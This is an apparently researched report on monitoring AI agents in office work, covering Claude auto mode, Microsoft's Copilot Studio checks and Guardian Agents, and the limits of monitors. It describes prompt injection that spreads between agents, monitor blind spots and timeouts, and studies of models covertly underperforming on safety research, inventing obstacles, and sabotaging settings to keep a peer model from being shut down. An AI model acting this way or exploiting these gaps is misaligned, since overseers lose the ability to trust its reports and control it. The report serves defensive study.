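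The monitor therefore needs only the earlier bank details, to see that the account has changed, and a rule that a changed account requires confirmation by phone. It doesn't need to determine whether the email is fraudulent.

### Auto mode in the Claude apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action before it happens. Safe actions go ahead, and when the check blocks a risky one, Claude looks for another way to do the task. Administrators of Enterprise plans receive an email before the default changes for them.

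The published safety data cover only Claude Code. Anthropic used its findings there to strengthen auto mode in all its products, which is a reason to expect some benefit for office work. But error rates measured on programmers' work don't predict how often the check would block a legitimate email or allow a payment to a fraudster.

Anthropic's announcement also doesn't specify what information the check receives in the other apps. If it gets only the user's messages and the tool calls, as in Claude Code, it can't determine where the printer's new account number came from. The announcement doesn't cover what happens when the check fails to return a result, either. Claude Code blocks the action in that case, which would be safer for payments too.

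Users can still choose a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which, according to Anthropic, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically. There are also some fixed limits. Anthropic's permissions guide for Claude in the Chrome browser lists purchases, trades and permanent file deletion among the actions Claude cannot take. Such limits protect users however persuasive an email is, but an accounts assistant that couldn't make payments would be of little use.

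### Microsoft's checks on tool calls

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building custom agents. When an agent plans to use a tool, Copilot Studio can first send the proposed call to a checking service, either Microsoft Defender or another company's product. According to Microsoft's documentation, the service receives the user's recent prompt and chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, the identities of the agent and the user, the proposed call with its inputs, and the agent's reason for choosing that tool.

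The service therefore receives the tool outputs and the agent's explanation, both of which Anthropic withholds from Claude Code's monitor. This makes it more likely to notice that the printer's account number is new, if the agent has opened the supplier's record. But text planted in the tool outputs, or the agent's explanation, could mislead it.

The service can only allow or block a whole call. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for a competing checking service, explains that a rule meant to alter a call only produces a report, and the call goes ahead unchanged. A company that wants to remove one confidential figure from an email therefore has to block the whole email.

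After a block, a Copilot Studio agent stops and tells the user that the message was blocked. Defender also alerts the security team, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. A false alarm does more harm in Copilot Studio, where it ends the task, than with Claude, which usually looks for another way to do the task when an action is refused.

The service has one second to answer. If it doesn't, according to Microsoft, the agent proceeds as if the call were approved. Administrators can change this default to "Block the query". A note in Microsoft's instructions still states that the call proceeds after one second, but CrowdStrike's documentation states that the administrator's setting applies. A company that depends on the stricter setting should test whether it works.

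The choice of default changes both error rates. Let *q* be the share of checks that time out, and suppose that timeouts are unrelated to whether an action is dangerous. With a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *f* among the checks that do finish, the overall rates are

allow on timeout: misses = *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*

block on timeout: false alarms = *f* + (1 − *f*)*q*

If the miss rate *m* is 10 percent, the false alarm rate *f* is 0.4 percent and 2 percent of checks time out, allowing the actions whose checks time out raises the miss rate to 11.8 percent, while blocking them raises the false alarm rate to 2.4 percent, six times what it was. Microsoft's default of allowing them makes sense for an agent that answers questions about office hours. Blocking is better for payments, despite a few more delays, because a clerk can retry a blocked payment but may never recover a stolen one. The time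 limit also restricts the choice of monitor, because a model that writes out careful reasoning often needs more than a second.

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents from many makers, has a similar check, released as a preview in April (Microsoft, 2026). It evaluates the actions an agent attempts and can block them before they run. According to Microsoft's overview, it inspects users' prompts, tool calls and the tools' responses. The overview doesn't specify a time limit for the check or what happens if it doesn't respond.

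Devicebase's *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026), a copy of a Microsoft release note, explains that the Agent 365 check can block actions in real time for agents connected through Microsoft's gateway. Agents that only include Microsoft's software kit get detection and alerts. The commentator Rod Trent adds that the default rule records suspicious actions but lets them finish, so an administrator has to write a custom rule to block them. The check also doesn't cover tools that the company hasn't registered.

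### Risk scores for agents

Purview, Microsoft's software for protecting data, assigns each agent a risk level based on how the agent handles sensitive data, and administrators can attach restrictions to that level (Oberoi, *Security as the core primitive*, 2025). Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) compares agents to human insiders and describes a policy that Purview applies automatically to agents built in Copilot Studio and in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. The policy raises an alert when an agent's activity passes set thresholds.

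A score of this kind compares an agent's behaviour over time with a threshold, rather than an action with a request. If the accounts assistant usually opens 40 supplier records a month and opens 4,000 in one night, its score should rise, even if every call looked reasonable on its own. But one payment to the wrong account would hardly affect a score built on the handling of sensitive data. The score could also wrongly suggest that an assistant is stealing data when it opens thousands of records for an audit the clerk asked for.

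Purview is one of three sources of such ratings. Microsoft (2026) described the other two in March. Defender estimates whether someone has compromised an agent, and Entra, which manages logins, looks for problems with the agent's identity. Security teams can block an agent's actions based on these ratings. In November, Microsoft (2026) began a preview that combines the risk information in one continuously updated view.

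The deployed checks differ in what they can catch and how soon:

| Check | What it sees | When it can block | If no verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode in most Claude apps | Each action; Anthropic has described the full input only for Claude Code | Before the action | Not stated; Claude Code blocks |
| Copilot Studio | Prompt, chat history, earlier tool outputs, proposed call, agent's reason | Before the call | Allows after one second by default |
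| Agent 365 | Prompts, tool calls and tool responses | Before the call, on covered routes with a blocking rule | Not stated |
| Purview risk level | Record of how the agent has handled sensitive data | Later, through restrictions tied to the level | No verdict needed, since it doesn't hold up individual actions |

A company could sensibly use a score alongside a check on each call, since the score can detect small steps that add up slowly. The score can't replace the check, because a pattern of bad payments emerges only after the money has been sent.

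### EchoLeak and data that leaves in an answer

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's work email and files. An email from an outsider could cause Copilot to leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

The data could leave through Copilot's answer, without any call to a tool for sending messages. A monitor that reviews only tool calls does not check the answer. It might have checked the earlier search, but a search of the user's own files in response to the user's own question looks entirely proper. The kind of action check described above would therefore probably not have applied.

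Developers can close this gap by treating an answer as an action whenever displaying it can send something outside the company. In the earlier notation, displaying such an answer changes *o*, the state of the outside world, just as sending an email does. Ordinary software can prevent some of the harm by blocking answers from contacting outside servers, and a monitor can inspect the text before the user receives it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Targets AI-Era Threats with Project Perception and Stronger Agent Security* reports that Defender can inspect both prompts and responses for agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry.

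Another defence is to keep sensitive material away from the assistant. Oberoi describes a Purview feature that excludes files with sensitivity labels from Copilot's processing. The feature works without detecting an attack, because Copilot can't reveal a file it never reads, but it protects only files that somebody has labelled.

### Results on office tasks

Researchers have tested agents and defences on simulated office work, but the tests measure different things. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang and colleagues at Salesforce gave agents sales and customer service tasks, some of which involved requests for confidential information. The agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless their instructions mentioned it, and such instructions often made them worse at their tasks. The models tested are now old, so the result is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common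 it is today.

Attacks on office agents look more manageable in benchmarks. In 2026, AgentSentry, the defence that replays an agent's steps, stopped every attack on AgentDojo's office tasks. But AgentDojo's requests mostly determine the right action in advance, unlike a request such as "deal with the supplier emails". On tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads, ARGUS let only 3.8 percent of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 87.5 percent of its tasks when not under attack. Under attack it completed far fewer, both with ARGUS and with no defence.

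False alarms may be the more immediate problem. Suppose the accounts assistant makes 40 legitimate payments a month. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured on simulated banking and messaging tasks, Claude Code's monitor would block about five of them, and Codex's would block about one every three or four months. A clerk would probably switch off a monitor that blocked five good payments a month. Both monitors came from coding products, so one designed for accounts work might do better.

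These benchmarks don't test the office products as companies use them. Microsoft's article on runtime protection describes three attacks that Defender would block, including one on the finance agent's mailbox, but gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. Attacks chosen to illustrate a product are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack or a request from an honest supplier that has changed banks.

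### Agents inside suppliers' platforms

A gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. The Hacker News points out that many new agents run inside software that the organization using them doesn't control. Copilot works inside Microsoft 365, Claude Tag inside the messaging service Slack, and other agents inside Salesforce and Workday. An agent in Salesforce can read a customer's record and write a comment on it without sending anything through the organization's gateway.

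If the accounts assistant ran on the systems of the company's accounting software supplier, the payment might be an internal operation of that software. The company's own monitor would then receive no call that it could hold, and the company might first learn of a problem from its bank statement. It would have to rely on whatever checks the supplier offered.

The article gives no count to support its claim that most agents never send traffic through a gateway, and it appears to come from Reco, a security company with an interest in the problem. But gateways do miss some agents because of how these products work. Gateways can also be attacked. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for AI traffic, and one security firm put the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500.

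Microsoft is trying to extend its monitoring to agents on other companies' platforms. It reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, and that the register can now include agents from suppliers such as Salesforce, Databricks and Amazon. On some platforms, administrators can also see what an agent was asked, what it did and whether it succeeded. Each connected agent is due to get its own identity, which will let a company revoke that agent's access.

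Records of what agents did help a company find and investigate them, but don't let it stop an action. A company that buys an agent inside someone else's software should ask whether the supplier lets an outside service approve actions before they happen, as Copilot Studio does. If it doesn't, the company needs limits at a point it still controls, which for payments is the bank.

### What employees give up

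A monitor that reads everything an office agent reads will see a lot of private information about employees. An employee might ask the agent to reschedule meetings around hospital appointments, or to help word a complaint about a manager. A coding agent's record can also contain private information, but an inbox contains much more.

According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, Defender in Agent 365 collects identifiers of the users in each session and, depending on how the developer has set up the agent, the session's inputs and outputs. It keeps session data for up to 30 days, and data shared with Defender XDR, Microsoft's wider system for investigating attacks, for up to 180 days. Defender also shares data with other Microsoft products that the customer has licensed. Microsoft doesn't use the data to train generative foundation models unless the customer instructs it to.

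Microsoft warns that if a company sends its Copilot Studio calls to another supplier for checking, the supplier may process and store the data in a different region under different policies. The clerk, and the printer's bookkeeper who wrote the email, may not know that a third company has a copy.

Contextual integrity applies to the monitor as well as the agent. An employee who tells a human resources assistant about an illness expects the information to reach human resources. If a security analyst can read the same conversation a month later, the company has created a new flow of information, and the employee's consent to the first flow doesn't cover it. Security is a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't require letting everyone with access to the monitoring system read every session.

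Companies can intrude less and still keep the check, for example by showing people only the flagged sessions, as OpenAI does. Developers who use Agent 365 can control what their agents' records contain, though leaving out the text makes a later investigation harder. For the printer's payment, the software could record that the account number came from an outside email and differs from the one in the supplier's record. That would be enough to stop the payment without storing the rest of the clerk's inbox.

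## Agents that supervise other agents

If a company runs more agents than its staff can follow, it can have AI systems supervise them. The monitors described so far do a limited version of this job by comparing a proposed action with a request and returning a verdict.

An orchestrator divides a task among subagents, gives each one instructions and combines their results. In the accounts department, an orchestrator could take the clerk's request, have one subagent read the invoices and have another make the payments. It is responsible for its subagents in the sense that it chose what to delegate and is the only agent the clerk deals with. But it is also trying to get the invoices paid, and this conflict of interest makes it a poor judge of its subagents. OpenAI gave Codex's approval decisions to a separate agent to avoid the same conflict.

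A guardian agent watches many agents, often from several departments, and can limit or stop them, but takes no part in the task itself. Suppose 40 assistants each pay the same unfamiliar account in one afternoon. Each payment may look ordinary to the monitor that judges it, but a guardian agent that compares the assistants can find the pattern.

### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft announced Guardian Agents, a product of this kind, on 19 October 2026. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presents the product as part of a set of features for containing the risk from agents and continuously adapting their protection. It extends Project Perception, a system of security agents that Microsoft introduced in July.

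Microsoft calls the problem the "agentic insider". Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, argued that companies can't fully trust frontier models because developers design them to get results (Riley, 2026, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*). She expects some models to pursue goals in unintended ways and to collude with other agents in doing so.

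Microsoft's Guardian Agents investigate when an AI agent's risk score changes. Microsoft's software continuously updates each agent's score using signals from login, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, reports that Guardian Agents help security staff understand why the risk changed, examine the evidence, recommend containment or apply it, and use what they learn to strengthen policies.

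Separate access controls limit what a risky agent may still do. At first, the agent might keep permission to read but lose permission to change anything. The controls can also hold its higher-impact actions until a person approves them, and the strictest controls isolate or stop the agent. For example, the accounts assistant could lose its payment tool mid-month but still read invoices.

People make most of their decisions in advance. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (2026), Abdo said that people set the policies and approval boundaries. Pogorelec adds that people keep control of "consequential decisions", while Riley reports that Guardian Agents can apply containment on their own. These claims are consistent only if a company decides which kinds of containment are consequential. For example, cutting off the assistant that runs payroll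 on the last day of the month is consequential, but cutting off one that drafts newsletters probably isn't.

Gallot also wants security teams to have more insight into an agent's reasoning so they can judge whether its actions still fit the task. Microsoft gave no date for this, and visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence.

Microsoft's security platform Perception is too new for much independent evidence to exist. While it was still in preview as Project Perception, United Nations University asked in *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* whether the evidence matched the ambition. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* that the platform became generally available in November with four defensive agents and one that does reconnaissance.

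The false alarm rate would be especially useful to know. Suppose a guardian agent reassesses 18,000 agents once a day and wrongly restricts one in a thousand. It would interrupt 18 harmless agents a day, and somebody would have to find out why each had stopped working.

### How delegation makes a task look authorised

Delegation changes what a monitor compares. Let *u* be the clerk's request and *d* the instruction that the orchestrator writes for a subagent. A monitor that watches the subagent should judge its tool calls *t* against *u*. But the subagent's conversation begins with *d*, in the place where the user's message would normally stand. The monitor therefore computes

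J(*d*, *t*) instead of J(*u*, *t*)

As Anthropic explains, the orchestrator's instruction *is* the user message inside the subagent, so every delegated task looks fully authorised.

Suppose the orchestrator reads the printer's email itself, believes it, and tells the payment agent to pay £4,200 to the new account for the printing firm. The clerk's request contained no account number, but the orchestrator's instruction specifies the payee, the amount and the account. An outsider's unverified claim has become an exact order that appears to come from the user. The conservative rule described earlier treats everything an agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, but it gives no protection here because the payment agent hasn't chosen anything.

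Let *A*(*u*) be the set of actions that the clerk's request authorises, and *A*(*d*) the set that the delegated instruction would authorise if the clerk had written it. The delegation is safe if

*A*(*d*) ⊆ *A*(*u*)

A subagent that stays within *A*(*d*) also stays within what the clerk authorised. If the payment agent delegates in turn, the same condition has to hold at every step, because a single instruction that is too broad could let a subagent follow its instructions and still exceed what the clerk authorised.

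An instruction can become too broad when the orchestrator leaves something out. If the clerk wrote "only to the accounts in our supplier records, and ask me about anything else", and the orchestrator passes on only "pay these invoices", the subagent's monitor never receives the limit. Yang and colleagues found that stating the limits cut monitors' errors sharply, and an orchestrator that summarises the request can undo that improvement. The simplest fix is for the software to send the subagent's monitor the user's own words along with the instruction. This doesn't work in every case, because the request may depend on a long conversation that the software would also have to copy.

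### Anthropic's checks at delegation and on return

Claude Code runs its monitor at both ends of a handoff to a subagent. Starting a subagent is a tool call, so the monitor can check the instruction before the subagent exists. At that point the monitor still has the user's messages and can identify a task that the orchestrator chose itself. If the user didn't authorise the task, the monitor can block the delegation.

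While the subagent works, its tool calls go through the same kind of review as the main agent's. When it finishes, the monitor reviews the full history of its actions before the results go back to the orchestrator. Anthropic added this check because something a subagent reads can hijack it partway through a legitimate task. If the monitor finds a problem, the software still passes on the results but puts a security warning in front of them, and the orchestrator decides what to do.

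The two checks would catch different failures in the accounts department. Suppose the orchestrator, while preparing the payments, decides that the supplier records are out of date and tells a subagent to correct them. The clerk asked only for payments, so the check at delegation should block the instruction. Suppose instead that the orchestrator properly asks a subagent to list the invoices that are due, but a hidden instruction in one invoice makes the subagent copy the supplier list to an outside address. The delegated task was harmless, so the check at delegation would not catch this. The subagent's monitor should stop the copying when the subagent attempts it, and if that fails, the check on return could still catch it in the history.

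The printer's new account is harder to detect. If the check at delegation works like the rest of Claude Code's monitor, it doesn't receive the supplier's record, so it can't detect that the account is new unless the company's software attaches a note.

A check made when the payment agent returns its result comes too late to stop a payment. By then the £4,200 has left the bank, and a warning to the orchestrator can only prevent later mistakes. A company could solve this by having the payment agent prepare payments without sending them. The bank's software would release the batch only after the monitor had reviewed the agent's history, which would add a short delay.

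Another weakness of returning a warning instead of blocking the results is that the orchestrator may accept them anyway to complete its task. Anthropic's choice to warn makes sense for code, where blocking on a false alarm would waste an hour of a subagent's work and a programmer will probably review the changes. For a list of bank accounts, it is safer to withhold flagged results until a person has looked at them.

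### Instructions that spread between agents

Planted text can also spread through messages between agents. A hijacked agent can pass the hostile instruction to the next agent in its ordinary output, and the next agent may trust that output more than it would trust a stranger's email.

Researchers have demonstrated this in test systems. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that text planted in an email could get an AI email assistant to pass the text on to other assistants. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) found that groups of cooperating agents were highly susceptible to instructions that copied themselves from one agent to the next, even when the agents didn't share all their messages. Marking each message with the agent it came from reduced the spread considerably when combined with other defences. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer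 models are less likely to follow planted text, so the results are better evidence that instructions can spread this way than of how often they would today.

The arithmetic of epidemics shows what a monitor contributes. Suppose each hijacked agent sends messages to *k* others, a share *p* of the agents that receive the hostile text obey it, and a monitor misses a share *m* of the messages that carry it. Each hijacked agent then hijacks on average

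*R* = *k* × *p* × *m*

others. The instruction dies out if *R* is below 1 and keeps spreading if *R* is above 1. With 20 recipients and a 40 percent chance of obedience, *R* is 8 without a monitor. A monitor that misses 17 percent brings it down to 1.36, so the instruction still spreads, while one that misses 5.7 percent brings it down to 0.46. A moderate improvement in the miss rate can therefore make a large difference to the outcome.

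That calculation assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each copy. If every agent has the same monitor, text that gets past it once will probably get past it again, so *R* for that text may be close to 8. The problem is the same as with 400 assistants that share one monitor, except that here the attacker doesn't need to reach all of them. Limiting which agents may message each other lowers *k* and works whether or not anyone recognises the text. For example, the agent that reads the printer's invoices doesn't need to message the human resources assistant.

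### The argument for using agents as supervisors

The argument for supervision by AI rests on the premises that people can't keep up with agents, that a supervisor with a narrow task is easier to test than the agent it supervises, and that the supervisor's errors differ from the agent's.

Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* supports the first premise by arguing that defences built for human actors can't keep pace with agents and attacks at machine speed. A year ago, a phishing campaign took about fourteen days (Microsoft, 2026). Comparable activity recently took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000, so a security analyst who read the alert a few hours later would be too late.

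Volume is as much of a problem as speed. If a person could read a session in one minute, reading 20 million of the sessions that OpenAI's internal monitor processed in five months would have kept nearly 400 people busy full time, and their attention would have faded as the testers' did in Anthropic's study. The premise that people can't keep up with agents is sound, but it supports automatic supervision in general, which includes a payment limit in the bank's software as well as supervision by another agent.

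The premise about testing holds for a monitor that judges single actions. Its output is a verdict, so researchers can give it the same recorded actions many times and count the errors, as Yang and colleagues did. The premise fits a guardian agent much less well, because a guardian agent chooses which evidence to examine, forms a view of why an agent's behaviour changed and picks a response. Two investigations of the same incident may follow different paths, and more than one response may be acceptable. A guardian agent is therefore hard to test for many of the same reasons as an ordinary agent. A company can keep the guardian agent's task narrow by having it choose from a short list of restrictions, which ordinary software then carries out.

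In an opinion piece for SC Media, one writer recommends having agents monitor each other so that no single system becomes an unchecked point of failure. This works only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, which is the remaining premise and the one that matters most for safety.

### When two monitors miss the same actions

Suppose two monitors each miss a share *m* of dangerous actions, and an action goes ahead only if both allow it. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of dangerous actions that gets past both is

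*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With the 17 percent miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions, the second monitor's value depends almost entirely on ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Dangerous actions that pass both | First monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.9% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 17% | None |

Adding monitors doesn't necessarily help. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because all the monitors miss the same 9.3 percent of dangerous actions, while their other misses are independent. A third monitor would then reduce the combined miss rate only from 9.9 to about 9.3 percent, and further monitors would add almost nothing.

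Nobody has published the correlation between two monitors on real overeager actions, but there is related evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60 percent can't be used as a value of ρ, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, and exam questions aren't permission decisions. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that models' errors are independent, even when a company buys its agent and its monitor from different suppliers.

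A second monitor has to catch enough problems itself, as well as miss different ones from the first. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's works out at only about 0.09, but the testers missed so much that they added almost nothing to auto mode.

For the printer's payment, the information the monitors receive matters more than which models they are. Two models from different companies will tend to fail together if neither receives the supplier's record. A short program that checks the account number against that record would fail for different reasons, such as an error in the record.

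### Models that judge themselves and each other

Critics object that when a company uses a model to monitor another copy of that model, the monitor is not independent, because it shares any bad habit or blind spot the model got from training. OpenAI has replied that it uses several monitors, including older models.

Using older models as monitors is a reasonable partial answer, because a fault that entered during the newest model's training won't necessarily be present in its predecessor. But models from one company usually share much of their training, and the older model is also weaker, so it may not understand what the newer one is doing. Data on how often older monitors catch what the newest one misses would make this answer much stronger.

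Research on leniency supports part of the objection. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries above others' even when people judged them equally good. Training models to recognise their own text better also strengthened this preference. But a model that prefers its own summaries won't necessarily tolerate its own dangerous actions.

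In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to monitoring, in which models judged code and tool calls for correctness or risk. The models were more lenient when an action appeared in the conversation as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a fresh conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this effect by itself. An agent therefore shouldn't review an action in the conversation where it proposed it. A separate monitor that starts from its own instructions avoids this particular bias, even if it is the same model. The finding also casts doubt on some published error rates, because researchers often test monitors on actions that a different model produced.

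Models may also protect other models. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, placed leading models in invented situations where their work could lead to another model being shut down. Some introduced deliberate errors or changed system settings to prevent it, although nobody had asked them to protect the other model. The researchers designed these scenarios to bring the behaviour out, so they don't show how often it would occur in an accounts department. The findings still matter for how a company writes a guardian agent's instructions, because asking the agent whether to shut another agent down gives it a reason to think about another model's survival, which asking whether a payment fits a request does not.

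### Work done badly on purpose

A supervisor can also fail because an agent does too little. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when it described the work as research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap.

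OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The comparison at the centre of runtime monitoring is poorly suited to detecting it, because every action may lie within *A*, the set that the request authorises, while the harm comes from what the agent didn't do. For example, if the accounts assistant reports that it couldn't open the printer's invoice, a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions has nothing to block.

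A monitor also learns little from a single session. On these figures, the model failed on 84 of every 100 items even when the work was described as being about capabilities, and on 90 when it was described as being about safety. Only about 6 of those 90 failures are in excess of the capabilities rate, so a monitor that examines one failure at a time will usually see an honest one. A researcher needs roughly 490 graded items under each description to reliably detect the difference between success rates of 10 and 16 percent.

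This is an argument for supervising agents across many sessions, which a guardian agent could do and a monitor of single actions can't. But the supervisor would have to compare results on similar tasks, and few offices have tasks that match so closely or anyone to grade them. OpenAI also found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. A supervisor built on the same model might share those doubts, while one built on GPT-5.6 Sol might not, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's older monitors. An open refusal would have left the decision with a person, and OpenAI says it would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

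### Who supervises the supervisor

A second guardian agent could watch the first, but it would need supervision too, so the chain has to end in something that isn't a language model. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft's approach is to surround the models with deterministic controls, independent evidence and containment boundaries. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". That standard applies to Guardian Agents as much as to the agents they watch.

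People can still supervise a supervisor without reading everything it reads, by planting test cases. If the company's security staff insert 100 mock violations a month into the record and the supervisor misses 17, they can estimate its current miss rate at 17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 26 percent. A capable model may recognise some of the tests, which would make this estimate too low. Staff should also check a random sample of the actions the supervisor allowed, since test cases cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

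A guardian agent's own permissions need limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything it might do there. The distinction is especially important for a supervisor with credentials across the whole company. It should be able to take permissions away but not grant them. If *B* is the set of actions the organisation allows an agent to take, the guardian agent may replace *B* with a smaller set *B*′, where

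*B*′ ⊂ *B*

and only a person may restore *B*. An attacker who takes over the guardian agent can then stop work but can't use it to authorise a payment. For the same reason, it shouldn't be able to edit its own instructions, change the limits on its powers or delete its logs. Microsoft keeps its monitoring outside the container in which an agent runs, so a compromised agent can't switch the monitoring off. That protects the supervisor from interference with its software, but not from misleading text in the evidence it examines.

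Stopping work can also do harm, so a guardian agent's freedom to act without approval should depend on how easily a person can undo what it does. It could switch all 400 assistants to read-only access without asking, because a person can reverse that in a minute and a poisoned document may be spreading. The guardian should need approval to shut down the accounts system or delete an agent's working files.

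Responsibility can't end with the guardian agent, because it can't repay the £4,200 or be dismissed. A register of agents helps only if it identifies a person responsible for each one. Microsoft lists who owns each agent among the questions raised by its 50 million registered agents, and the same question applies to supervising agents. For each supervising agent, a company should name somebody who can change its policy, receives its error rates and has the authority to switch it off. That person is responsible for where the approval boundary lies, while the supplier is responsible for whether the product works as documented. How much the supplier must pay when the product fails will depend on the contract and the law.

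It can be unfair to hold the last person who clicked "approve" responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people can be blamed for failures in automated systems over which they had little control. If the guardian agent pauses the payment to the printer and shows the clerk only a payee, an amount and a button, the clerk will probably approve it, and the record will show that a human authorised the fraud. The clerk can fairly be held responsible only if the approval request states that the account number came from an email and differs from the one on file, and the clerk has time to phone the printer.
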